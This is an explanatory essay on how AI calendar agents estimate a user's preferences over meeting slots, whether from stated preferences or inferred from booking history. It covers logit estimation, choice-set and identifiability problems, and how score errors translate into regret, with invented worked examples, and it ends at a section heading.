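# Stated and inferred preferences in calendar agents, and how their errors affect delegated decisions

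## What a value function over time slots is and where it comes from

A calendar agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers meeting requests and books meetings for a person. Most requests leave more than one time possible. To choose one, the agent needs a measure of how much its user wants each time. This measure is usually a value function, which gives every time slot a number, with higher numbers for the slots the user wants more. The user can state these numbers, or they can be estimated from the user's past meetings.

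Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents negotiate for the people they represent. In its calendar tasks, one agent manages a person's day and a second agent asks for a meeting. The benchmark assumes that the first agent has a value function, a score from 0 to 1 for every slot, which "could be provided explicitly by the user or inferred from their calendar history", and it supplies the scores at the start. This is a sensible simplification for a test of negotiation, because with doubtful scores nobody could tell bad bargaining from bad information. According to Microsoft's *Generating data*, the documentation for the software that produces the tasks, a language model invents the employees and their calendars, and the software then assigns each employee a preference for mornings or afternoons. The preferences are therefore neither stated by a user nor inferred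 from calendar history. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which uses the same calendar setting to train small language models, also starts from a ready-made value function.

An agent working for a real person has no generator to supply the value function, so its designers must choose between asking the user for preferences and inferring them from the calendar. The two methods can disagree. Microsoft Research does not examine which one comes closer to what the user wants, or how wrong values affect the user.

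### Terms for the functions and for the decisions

The true value function, v(t), is how much the user actually wants slot t. It is the standard for judging the stated and inferred value functions. A stated value function comes from what the user says, whether as scores, a ranking, answers to "this slot or that one?", or a sentence such as "no calls before ten". An inferred value function comes from what the user did, which here means the bookings in the calendar history.

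A stated value function need not contain any number the user gave. A person or a program has to convert "no calls before ten" into a score for 9:30, and when a language model does this, some of the error may come from the model.

The choice set is the options available when someone makes a choice. Philosophers and economists usually call it the alternative set, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds the usual condition that the options are mutually exclusive. For a one-hour meeting between two people, the choice set is the slots free on both calendars. The choice set also affects how much a past booking reveals about a user's preferences. Choosing 15:00 when the whole day was open is some evidence that the user likes 15:00, but it is much weaker evidence if only 15:00 and 17:00 were left.

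A delegated decision is a choice the agent makes for the user without the user picking the option. If the agent offers three slots and the user clicks on one, the user has made the final choice, although the agent decided which three to offer. People seem to care about who makes that final choice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of adults on 45 everyday and work scenarios. Respondents distinguished between how much of a task an AI system should carry out and who should have the final say, and many of their written answers favoured letting the system do much of the work while a human kept oversight or approval. Errors in the value function do the most harm where the user has given up that last check.

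Delegation can also go wrong even when the value function is accurate. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation when AI agents act for people, calls delegation faithful when the agent represents the person's welfare and productivity correctly and gives no weight to any objective of its own. An agent that assigns a high value to 9:00 when its user hates that time misrepresents her preferences. An agent whose maker earns money per booked meeting may represent her preferences accurately and still book too many meetings. An agent with an accurate value function and no other objective can still lose a negotiation with the other side's agent, which is the failure that Microsoft Research set out to measure.

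Two quantities describe how good a delegated decision was. If C is the choice set and a is the slot the agent books, then

regret = (highest v(t) among the slots t in C) − v(a).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the agent books the best available slot. The hit rate is the share of decisions in which the agent picks the truly best option. An agent that always books the second-best slot has a hit rate of zero, but its regret is small if that slot is nearly as good as the best. An agent that picks the best slot nine times in ten may still incur large regret on the tenth meeting if it books an hour the user cannot stand.

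The benchmark's own outcome score is a close relative of regret. In the notation of *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a booked slot earns

(v(deal) − v_min) / (v_max − v_min),

where v_max and v_min are the user's values for the best and the worst slot free on both calendars. One minus this score is the regret divided by the distance between best and worst. That division puts every task on the same footing, and it also hides how much was at stake. If the free slots run from 0.50 to 0.52, booking the worst of them scores 0, exactly as it does when they run from 0.10 to 0.90.

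### When a ranking is enough and when sizes matter

Some uses of a value function need only the order of the slots. Suppose a user's values for three slots are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10. An agent that always books the highest-valued free slot would make the same bookings if the values were 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59, because the order is the same. Scores that carry only an order are called ordinal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good ordinal representation.

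Even an order over slots requires the user's preferences to be transitive and complete. Transitive means that a user who prefers 10:00 to 13:00 and 13:00 to 15:00 must also prefer 10:00 to 15:00. Complete means that for every pair of slots, the user prefers one or is indifferent. According to the encyclopedia entry, people often lack complete preferences and do not need them. For example, someone who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four. Knowing the user's favourite slot is often not enough for a calendar agent, because that slot is often taken and the agent must then choose among slots the user may never have compared.

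Cardinal scores also show how much better one slot is than another. On an interval scale, the kind that matters most here, differences between scores can be compared, so the step from 0.60 to 0.90 is three times the step from 0.50 to 0.60. The classic method for setting such a scale, from Frank Ramsey and later from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. It assigns 1 to the best slot and 0 to the worst. A slot is then worth 0.60 if the user is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best slot and a 40% chance of the worst. Few people would answer such questions about their calendars, so a user's casual "about a 7 out of 10" is weaker evidence of how much they prefer one slot to another than of which they prefer.

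An agent that does more than pick the top slot from a ranked list needs an estimate of how much better one slot is than another. For example, if it scores time of day and travel separately and adds the scores, it needs an estimate of how much extra travel a better hour is worth. Adding the scores also assumes that the value of one does not depend on the other, which is doubtful for someone who minds a long trip only early in the morning.

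Negotiation also depends on the sizes of the differences between values. Moving from the best slot to the second-best may lose the user almost no value or nearly all of it, and the ranking is the same in both cases. The outcome score above uses these sizes for this reason. With values of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, the middle slot scores 0.625. Squaring the values keeps their order but lowers the middle slot's score to about 0.44. Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the score, so it needs only an interval scale.

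An agent also needs to know how much better one slot is than another to decide whether to interrupt the user with a question. Suppose it has a 30% chance of choosing wrongly between two slots, and the annoyance of a question that would settle the choice is equivalent to losing 0.05 in value. If the wrong slot is worse by 0.40, the expected loss from guessing is 0.12, so the agent should ask. If it is worse by 0.02, the expected loss is 0.006, so the agent should guess.

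A value function must also assign a value to not meeting at all. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* gives a failed negotiation an outcome value of zero, the same as a meeting in the worst feasible slot. A real user may well prefer no meeting to one at 17:00, or may need the meeting enough to accept any hour.

### What makes a value function the true one

So far v has stood for what the user in fact wants, which assumes that such a fact exists. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what that fact would be, and some doubt that there is one.

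One tradition defines a user's true values as those she would hold after thinking the matter through calmly, with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. On this view, a user can be wrong about her own calendar, which seems right. For example, she may ask for 9:00 because she has forgotten that she never sleeps well after her Monday evening class. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what a given person would prefer after such ideal reflection. An agent that claims to know these preferences better than the user does is also close to paternalism.

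Another tradition looks at how things turned out. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. On this view, one could score a slot by asking the user to rate the meeting afterwards. But such ratings have errors of their own. The paper describes patients who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and gave an overall rating later. The overall rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, though lengths varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes. If meetings work the same way, which the study did not test, a later rating would barely reflect an extra half hour. Kahneman and colleagues also limit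 their claim to cases where someone has already judged experience to be the right criterion. Experience is the wrong criterion for many meetings, since people sit through dull ones to get things done.

A more radical answer is that often no value exists until someone asks for it. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews experiments in which two equivalent ways of asking produced opposite rankings. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest win and a bet with a low chance of a large one, and later named a selling price for each. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the riskier one. If scheduling preferences behave like this, a user's scores from 0 to 1 and pairwise choices could yield different best slots, and nothing else would settle which is right. But Slovic also reports that researchers eliminated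 the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ordinary work supplies at least the repetition and some of the feedback, so a person with years of meetings behind her may have firmer preferences about a 15:00 slot than a gambler has about an unfamiliar bet.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems, arguing that if preferences form during interaction, a system helps produce the signals it then optimises for. If an agent fills a user's afternoons for a year, she may come to think of herself as an afternoon person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also holds that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and it objects to treating a numerical reward function as a full account of what someone cares about. It makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people are willing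 to weigh their values against one another on a single scale. Picking an hour for a meeting is probably one of the best candidates for that exception.

The choice between these standards can bias a comparison of stated and inferred values before anyone has collected data. Some economists hold that preferences are just patterns of choice. On that view, a value function inferred from enough well-observed choices cannot be wrong, and a user who says she hates the slots she keeps choosing is mistaken. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between new but similar lotteries. An agent given the earlier choices matched 74% of the later ones, and an agent given the written instructions matched 71%. This hit rate treats the person's own later choices as the truth. The gap was largest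 among people whose choices more often showed certain well-known departures from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. If those departures are mistakes that the same people would correct on reflection, then some of the first agent's measured accuracy comes from copying mistakes. The measure is fair for Ellis and Huang's purpose, which was to study how well people communicate the choices they would go on to make. It would be less fair as a measure of how well an agent serves someone who accepts too many late meetings and wishes she didn't.

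### An invented example with five slots

In this example, an invented user has five possible slots for a meeting. The figures are also invented, and they include the user's true value for each slot on an interval scale, which is never available in a real case.

| Slot | True value | Stated value | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10:00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13:00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
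| 15:00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 17:00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The stated values could come from a single loose remark: "I like mornings, and nothing late, please." The user means 10:00, after coffee and email, but the agent applies "mornings" to 9:00 as well and scores that slot 0.30 too high. She did not mention the early afternoon, so the agent gives both 13:00 and 15:00 a neutral 0.50. That undervalues both slots and misses her preference for 15:00 over 13:00.

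The inferred values could come from counting bookings. Her colleagues often propose 15:00 because it suits them, and she accepts because she doesn't mind it, so the slot looks like her favourite. Half the team has a standing meeting at 10:00, so hardly anyone proposes that hour, the one she likes best, and its score drops to 0.50. Few colleagues are at their desks by 9:00, which lowers that score too. The 0.30 at 17:00 reflects a regular call with an overseas office that she joins out of duty.

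## What past bookings can and cannot reveal about preferences

Counting the invented user's bookings gave 15:00 the highest inferred value and put her real favourite, 10:00, well below it. An agent can correct much of that error if it knows which slots were free for each booking. Other errors remain however much calendar history the agent has, and correcting them requires an assumption about the user or evidence from outside the calendar.

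### Choice as evidence of preference

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference that goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumer demand. Older theories started with a person's preferences and derived her choices from them. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, revealed preference theory starts with the choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of them. If a user books 10:00 when 15:00 is also free, she reveals a preference for 10:00. The theory requires her choices to be consistent, so she should not book 15:00 on another day when 10:00 is free.

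Amartya Sen has criticised the idea that choices alone reveal preferences since *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a user books a shared room at 10:00 when 10:00, 11:00 and 15:00 are free, but books it at 15:00 when only 10:00 and 15:00 are free. She seems to have reversed her preference, but she may be consistently following a rule never to take the last morning slot from her colleagues. An agent that sees only the bookings cannot tell whether she is.

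Psychology added a second difficulty. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, real choices show systematic patterns that are inconsistent or depend on irrelevant context, and that have no plausible bearing on anyone's welfare. Slovic's preference reversals are one example. A calendar agent can still use choices as evidence of what the user wants without treating them as the definition of it. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* uses "revealed" in this looser sense, for any inference from observed choices to preferences, wherever the preferences come from.

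### Estimating values with the logit model

Under Samuelson's test, a single inconsistent booking is a contradiction. A random-utility model allows for it. In such a model, each slot has a value v(t) plus a random term for whatever the observer cannot see, such as a bad night's sleep, and the user picks the slot with the highest total. With one convenient distribution for the random terms, this becomes the logit model, which economists associate with Daniel McFadden's work of 1974. The chance of booking slot t from choice set C is

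P(t) = exp(βv(t)) / (sum of exp(βv(s)) over all slots s in C).

The number β measures how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the user picks at random among the free slots, and with a very large β she almost always picks the best one. Machine-learning researchers call the same rule Boltzmann rationality. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses it to model people who give feedback to robots.

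To estimate v, the agent lists the past bookings and, for each one, the slots that were free. For any set of values, the formula gives the probability of each booking, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole history. The agent adjusts the values until this likelihood is as high as possible. Adding the same constant to every value changes none of the probabilities, so the agent can set one slot's value to zero and measure the others relative to it. Since hardly any two slots are alike, it would normally estimate a few weights, for features such as the hour, the travel or the gap since the last meeting, and add them up to get each slot's value.

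The bookings determine only the product of β and v. The invented user's true values are 0.90 for 10:00 and 0.75 for 15:00, a gap of 0.15. If she picks 10:00 five times as often when both are free, then β × 0.15 = ln 5, or about 1.61, so β is about 10.7. A gap of 0.30 with a β of about 5.4 would produce the same choices. This ambiguity matters only when the agent has to weigh the gap against something that never appears in the calendar, such as the user's annoyance at being asked a question.

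The agent can estimate the size of a preference only because the user is inconsistent. If she took 10:00 every time, the agent would learn that she prefers it, but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves a general version of this. Perfectly consistent comparisons carry information only about the order of preferences, while comparisons with logit noise also carry information about the size of the differences. The paper adds that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the user's inconsistent bookings come from misreading her calendar, an agent that uses the logit model will treat how often she misreads it as a measure of how much she cares.

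The logit model also handles near-duplicate slots badly. Suppose a user picks 10:00 over 15:00 at odds of five to one, and 15:30 then also becomes free. If the user sees no difference between 15:00 and 15:30, they should still pick 10:00 about 83% of the time. The model gives odds of 5 : 1 : 1, which lowers the predicted share for 10:00 to 71%.

### Eighty bookings and the slots that were open

Suppose a calendar holds 80 meetings, 60 at 15:00 and 20 at 10:00. Raw counts favour 15:00 by three to one. But 15:00 was free every time, while 10:00 was free only 24 times because of a standing team meeting.

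| Free slots | Meetings | Booked at 10:00 | Booked at 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 and 15:00 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 15:00 only | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The 56 meetings with one free slot carry no information about which hour the user prefers. The formula gives a lone slot a probability of 1 whatever its value, so these meetings only multiply the likelihood by 1. If p is the chance that she picks 10:00 when both slots are free, the likelihood is p²⁰(1 − p)⁴. It is highest at p = 20/24, so the estimated odds of her picking 10:00 are five to one, and β(v(10:00) − v(15:00)) is about 1.61. An agent that assumes both slots were always free estimates p as 20/80 and gets −1.10 for the same quantity, so it wrongly ranks 15:00 above 10:00.

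The corrected estimate rests on only 24 choices. Its standard error is about 0.55, which gives a 95% interval for the odds of about 1.7:1 to 15:1. The agent can be fairly confident that she prefers 10:00, but it can't estimate precisely how strongly.

The agent can make this correction only if it knows which slots were free, and a calendar rarely records that. It can partly reconstruct the user's free time from her other bookings if it knows when each one was made, but it usually cannot reconstruct the other person's. An entry may list the organiser, who is not always the person who suggested the hour. Refusals often leave no trace, because the meeting takes place at another time or not at all.

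Freedman and colleagues simulated what happens when a learner assumes the wrong choice set. In small grid worlds, a simulated person picked the best route from one set, and a robot interpreted the pick as if it came from another. When the robot's set contained all of the person's routes plus a better one she lacked, mean regret was 0.23, measured against what the robot would have done with the right set. When the robot's set contained a better route but was also missing some of hers, mean regret was 2.06. In that situation, the person's pick can be the worst route in the robot's set, and the robot then learns the opposite of what she wants. Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so a minority of cases accounted for the mean regret.

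Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger choice set when in doubt. A calendar agent should be careful with that advice, because assuming that every slot was free is the mistake behind the raw count. A large assumed set gives some protection when the user had at least two options, since it then also includes an option she rejected, but in 56 of the 80 meetings she had only one option.

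Even a complete record of free slots can mislead an agent, because the slots on offer may depend on what the user wants. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery platform where half the customers prefer a sushi restaurant and half a pizzeria. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it mostly to sushi lovers. The first sushi restaurant then gets 90% of the orders from customers who see the expensive one and 10% from those who don't. No customer's choice has changed, but the expensive restaurant appears to have made the first one more attractive. Wang proves that any pattern of choices can arise this way from a population of rational people.

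In the calendar example, the 24 meetings with 10:00 free may differ from the other 56. Perhaps most of the 24 are client calls, for which the user likes to be fresh, and she would rather have team meetings at 15:00. If the agent assumes nothing about the 56, the share of all 80 meetings for which she would have picked 10:00 could be anywhere from 25% (20/80) to 95% (76/80), so the bookings don't show which hour she usually prefers. The estimate of five to one assumes that her preference was the same in both groups.

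Wang derives bounds of this kind for whole populations. They are tight in the delivery example, where every customer could choose between the two popular restaurants. If everyone saw all three restaurants, between 45% and 50% would pick the first sushi restaurant. Wang can narrow the bounds to a single answer with data from several markets where customers' tastes differ but the same rule determines who sees which options, though one person's calendar has no obvious equivalent of such markets.

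### Acceptance, habit, bias and change

Much of a calendar consists of invitations that the user accepted, and accepting is easier than proposing another time. Suppose that, because of the effort and awkwardness involved, she proposes another time only if it is better by more than 0.20. She will then accept a 15:00 meeting even when 10:00 is free, because moving it would gain her only 0.15, but she will try to move a 13:00 meeting, because that would gain her 0.30. An accepted meeting therefore shows only that no free slot was enough of an improvement to justify a counterproposal. A counterproposal is much stronger evidence of her preferences, but the calendar usually doesn't record it.

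An invitation may also carry authority. One hypothesis in *Nudging to donate organs* is that people stick with the default option when they register as donors because they take it as a recommendation from experts. They may have no settled preference and follow the recommendation, or they may prefer to do whatever the experts recommend. A junior employee who accepts her manager's invitation for 17:00 could be in either position. In both cases, her acceptance doesn't show that she would choose 17:00 for herself.

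Recurring bookings can make the evidence for a preference look stronger than it is. If 12 of the 20 bookings at 10:00 belong to one weekly series, those 12 reflect a single decision by the user. That leaves nine decisions for 10:00 against four for 15:00. The odds fall to 2.25 to one, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to about 7, so the agent can no longer rule out that she prefers 15:00.

People also make choices that they would call mistakes. A user may accept an 8:00 call three weeks ahead and, the night before, wish she had refused. An agent that treats her choices as sensible apart from random noise will conclude that she likes 8:00 calls. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed a method that estimates certain biases together with the preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the method as covering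 short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give disproportionate weight to the immediate future. An agent using this method could infer that she accepts 8:00 calls because she underrates how unpleasant they will be. The method works only for biases that the designers thought to include.

Preferences also change, but the logit model above assumes they stay fixed over the whole history. The agent could use only recent bookings, but its estimate would be less certain. If only six of the 24 informative choices are recent and they split 5:1, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from roughly 0.6:1 to more than 40:1. Once the agent does the booking, its own decisions also enter the history, and it may mistake them for the user's.

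### What more history cannot settle

Suppose two users have identical calendars. One prefers 10:00, but her colleagues always propose 15:00 and she always agrees. The other prefers 15:00 and gets it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records has an error rate of at least one half in at least one of them. The procedure sees the same records in both worlds, so it recommends each slot with the same probability in both. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so at least one slot is recommended with probability one half or less, and the procedure errs at least half the time for the user who prefers that slot. More years of the same calendar would not help, but a reliable statement from the user would, as would an intervention,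 such as offering her 10:00, or a well-founded assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone cannot rule out any values, even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They split a person into a reward function, which is what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any values, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from those values.

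Choosing the simplest explanation of the bookings would not settle what the user values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values together, and they find that absurd explanations score very well. The user may value nothing and follow a fixed rule that happens to produce her bookings. She may value exactly whatever she booked, or hate it and always pick what she hates most. Each of these descriptions needs only a program for her behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible description must also generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter, and it is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Even a correct description has an opposite of almost the same length, in which the user dreads 10:00 and tries to get bad slots.

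These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible description is longer. They do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For meeting slots, it helps a lot to assume only that, other things being equal, the user picks better slots more often than worse ones. This excludes both the user who wants nothing and the one who aims for bad slots.

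A calendar does not show which bookings are lapses. When people attend meetings outside the hours they say they prefer, they may have described their preferences badly or given in to pressure. How they made the decision may offer a clue. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want him to win and think his cards are better because he seems confident. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on his manner would separate the two explanations. Similarly, an email that reads "five is painful, but I'll do it for you" suggests that the sender accepted a 17:00 meeting under pressure, not that they had described their preferences badly.

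An agent often does not need the complete value function. According to Skalse and colleagues, the remaining ambiguity is harmless exactly when every value function that fits the data leads to the same result in the task at hand. Under the logit model, adding 0.30 to the value of every slot for one meeting does not change the predicted choice. This ambiguity is harmless if the meeting will take place anyway, but not if the agent must decide whether to accept it, because the constant determines whether the best slot is better than no meeting. Without recorded refusals, the agent has no basis for estimating that constant.

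A change of circumstances can also make a harmless ambiguity harmful. Suppose a 9:00 meeting is worth 0.40 on average to a commuter whose train is late half the time. The meeting could be worth 0.80 when the train is on time and zero when it is late, or 0.40 either way. Her bookings would look the same in both cases. Once she starts working from home, the meeting is worth 0.80 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data, what a learner infers under one set of conditions may place no constraint on values once those conditions change. The result requires that values depend on what happens after the choice, as they do for the commuter.

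They also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each can resolve something the other cannot. Most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same, so they recommend data from several environments. Bookings from before and after the user began working from home would help with the 9:00 slot. More environments do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because some planner will fit the behaviour in all of them.

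### How far a wrong model of the user distorts her values

Any assumption that an agent makes about how its user chooses will be partly false. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when the possible actions form a continuum, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's true behaviour and the assumed model can cause a very large error in the inferred values. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner observed, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

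The encouraging result limits the expected squared error in the inferred values to at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the assumed model predicts the user's real choices. The constant c describes how sharply the likelihood falls as the values move away from their best fit, and the result requires c to stay above zero for every choice. For two slots in the logit model, this sharpness is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks her favourite. If she picks it five times in six, the sharpness is about 0.14 and 2/c is about 14. If she picks it 99 times in 100, 2/c is about 200 and the guarantee is far weaker. With only one free slot, the sharpness is zero, so the guarantee applies only if the agent first excludes such bookings.

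The guarantee also helps little when the model is badly wrong, as it is in the raw count of the 80 bookings. If the user really prefers 10:00 by five to one, a model that assumes both slots were free gives each of the 56 forced bookings a probability of one in six. The divergence averages about 1.25 over the 80 meetings. For comparison, a model that gives even odds to a certain outcome has a divergence of 0.69.

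Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in simulations of people who are short-sighted, overestimate their control or are still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. As the assumed model got closer to the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred goal fell steadily, with no sudden failures. This is good evidence that a better model makes the inferred goal more accurate, though the goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data identify one right answer, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

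In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found that a learner that knew a person's bias sometimes inferred her values better than it could have from a rational person. The more worrying result was that a learner that wrongly assumed ordinary logit noise did much worse, and this loss was far larger than the differences between one bias and another. For example, one simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off. The learner that assumes logit noise concludes that the better reward is worth little to her. A user who looks only at tomorrow's free slots, and so never considers Thursday at 10:00, would mislead a calendar agent in the same way.

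*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) suggests that this sort of inattention need not prevent estimation. The paper studies people for whom examining the options takes effort. In its simplest case, which leaves out unobserved differences between people, a researcher can recover the cost of attention and one part of utility from choice probabilities, even without knowing people's beliefs, which may be mistaken. Without knowing those beliefs, the researcher can recover only some features of the other part. The result relies on a good deal of assumed structure and on choice probabilities that a single calendar could supply only roughly.

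Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which departures from the standard models still allow sound inferences. They doubt anyone will ever fully remove ambiguity and false assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Choosing meeting times may be narrow enough to come close. They also point out that accuracy about a person's real preferences matters less when the aim is only to imitate her.

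An agent that starts booking today can also record what the old calendar lacks, including which slots were free, who suggested the hour and every refusal. On days picked at random, it can keep 10:00 free and offer it alongside 15:00. It would learn about as much from 24 meetings arranged this way as from the 24 in the example, without the worry that the example's meetings were a special kind.

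## How errors in a value function become worse decisions

However an agent gets its value function, some of the scores will be wrong. A wrong score harms the user only when it leads the agent to book a worse slot than it could have. Whether that happens depends on which slots are free and on the errors in their scores.

### How much regret an error allows

Let u(t) be the agent's score for slot t and v(t) the true value, both on the same scale, and suppose that no score is off by more than ε. Let b be the best slot in the choice set, and a the slot the agent books because it has the highest score. Then

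v(b) ≤ u(b) + ε ≤ u(a) + ε ≤ v(a) + 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because a has the highest score. Regret is v(b) − v(a), so it is at most 2ε. Regret reaches 2ε only if the agent overrates the slot it books by the full ε and underrates the best slot by the same amount. For example, if two slots are truly worth 0.60 and 0.40, errors of 0.10 can bring both scores to 0.50. If the agent then books the worse slot, its regret is 0.20.

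A slightly different calculation is more informative. Write e(t) for the error u(t) − v(t). Then

regret = [u(b) − u(a)] + [e(a) − e(b)] ≤ e(a) − e(b),

because the first bracket is never positive. Any error that all the slots share cancels out and does not change which slot the agent books.

In the earlier five-slot example, the mean absolute error is 0.13 for the stated value function and 0.19 for the inferred one. The agent's bookings and the regret they cause are as follows.

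| Free slots | Booking with stated values | Regret | Booking with inferred values | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10:00 | 0 | 15:00 | 0.15 |
| All except 10:00 | 9:00 | 0.35 | 15:00 | 0 |

The function that is less accurate on average leads to the better booking when 10:00 is unavailable. Its largest error is underrating 10:00 by 0.40, which does no harm when nobody can meet then. The stated function rates 10:00 correctly but overrates 9:00 and underrates 15:00, and those errors matter when 10:00 is unavailable. If an agent always books the top-scoring slot, errors lead to a worse decision only when they put a worse slot above the best available one.

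The better function for this user therefore depends on how often 10:00 is free. Suppose the other four slots are always free and 10:00 is free for a share q of her meetings. Average regret is then 0.35(1 − q) with the stated values and 0.15q with the inferred ones. These are equal at q = 0.70. If a standing team meeting leaves 10:00 free only 30% of the time, average regret is 0.245 with the stated values and 0.045 with the inferred ones, but a designer who compared the functions by mean error alone would choose the stated values.

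### The chance and the cost of a wrong pick

The bound gives the worst case. To find the typical loss, suppose that two slots are free, that the better one is worth Δ more, and that the agent's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The difference between the two scores is then normal with mean Δ and standard deviation σ√2. The agent picks the wrong slot when this difference is negative, which has probability

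P(wrong) = Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wrong pick costs Δ, so the expected loss is Δ × Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)). With σ = 0.1, the results are:

| True gap Δ | Chance of a wrong pick | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 44% | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.018 |
| 0.10 | 24% | 0.024 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.022 |
| 0.20 | 8% | 0.016 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.005 |
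| 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.001 |

The expected loss is greatest when the gap in value between the slots is moderate, peaking at about 0.24σ for a gap of about 1.06σ. The agent often picks the wrong slot when the two are nearly equal, but the user hardly cares. As the gap widens, a mistake matters more to the user but becomes rare.

Averaged over many decisions, the loss falls faster than the error does. If true gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and σ is small, the average loss is about σ²/2, or 0.005 for σ = 0.1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.2. Halving the error therefore cuts the average loss to a quarter, because mistakes become rarer and the remaining ones tend to be between slots that are closer in true value.

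Assuming independent errors often overstates the error in comparing neighbouring slots. An agent that overrates 15:00 probably overrates 15:30 too, and the shared part of the error cancels in the comparison. If each error has standard deviation σ and their correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is σ, compared with σ√2 for independent errors.

### Errors that repeat

The formula describes errors that are drawn anew for each decision. Suppose 10:00 is worth 0.10 more than 15:00, and the agent books 100 meetings for which both are free. With random errors of σ = 0.1, it books 15:00 about 24 times and loses about 2.4 in total value. If it instead has no random error but always underrates 10:00 by 0.15 relative to 15:00, it books 15:00 all 100 times and loses 10. A systematic error of 0.05 alone would cause no loss, because it is smaller than the 0.10 gap. Random error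 can reduce the loss from a large systematic error. With both the 0.15 error and the random errors, the agent would book 15:00 about 64 times and lose about 6.4.

An error that arises by chance can still repeat. If an agent estimates a user's preference from 24 bookings, the estimate may be too high or too low by chance, and the agent will use it in later decisions until new bookings correct it. Until then, the error is as bad for the user as a systematic one. More booking history reduces this kind of error, but not errors caused by false assumptions.

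The same distinction applies to stated preferences. If a language model rereads "I like mornings" before each booking and scores 9:00 somewhat differently each time, part of its error is random. If it converts the sentence to scores once and saves them, the same error carries over to every later booking. This consistent error is easier to notice and correct than scattered ones, since a user who sees that the agent keeps booking 9:00 can fix every later decision with one remark.

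### Why the chosen slot tends to be overrated

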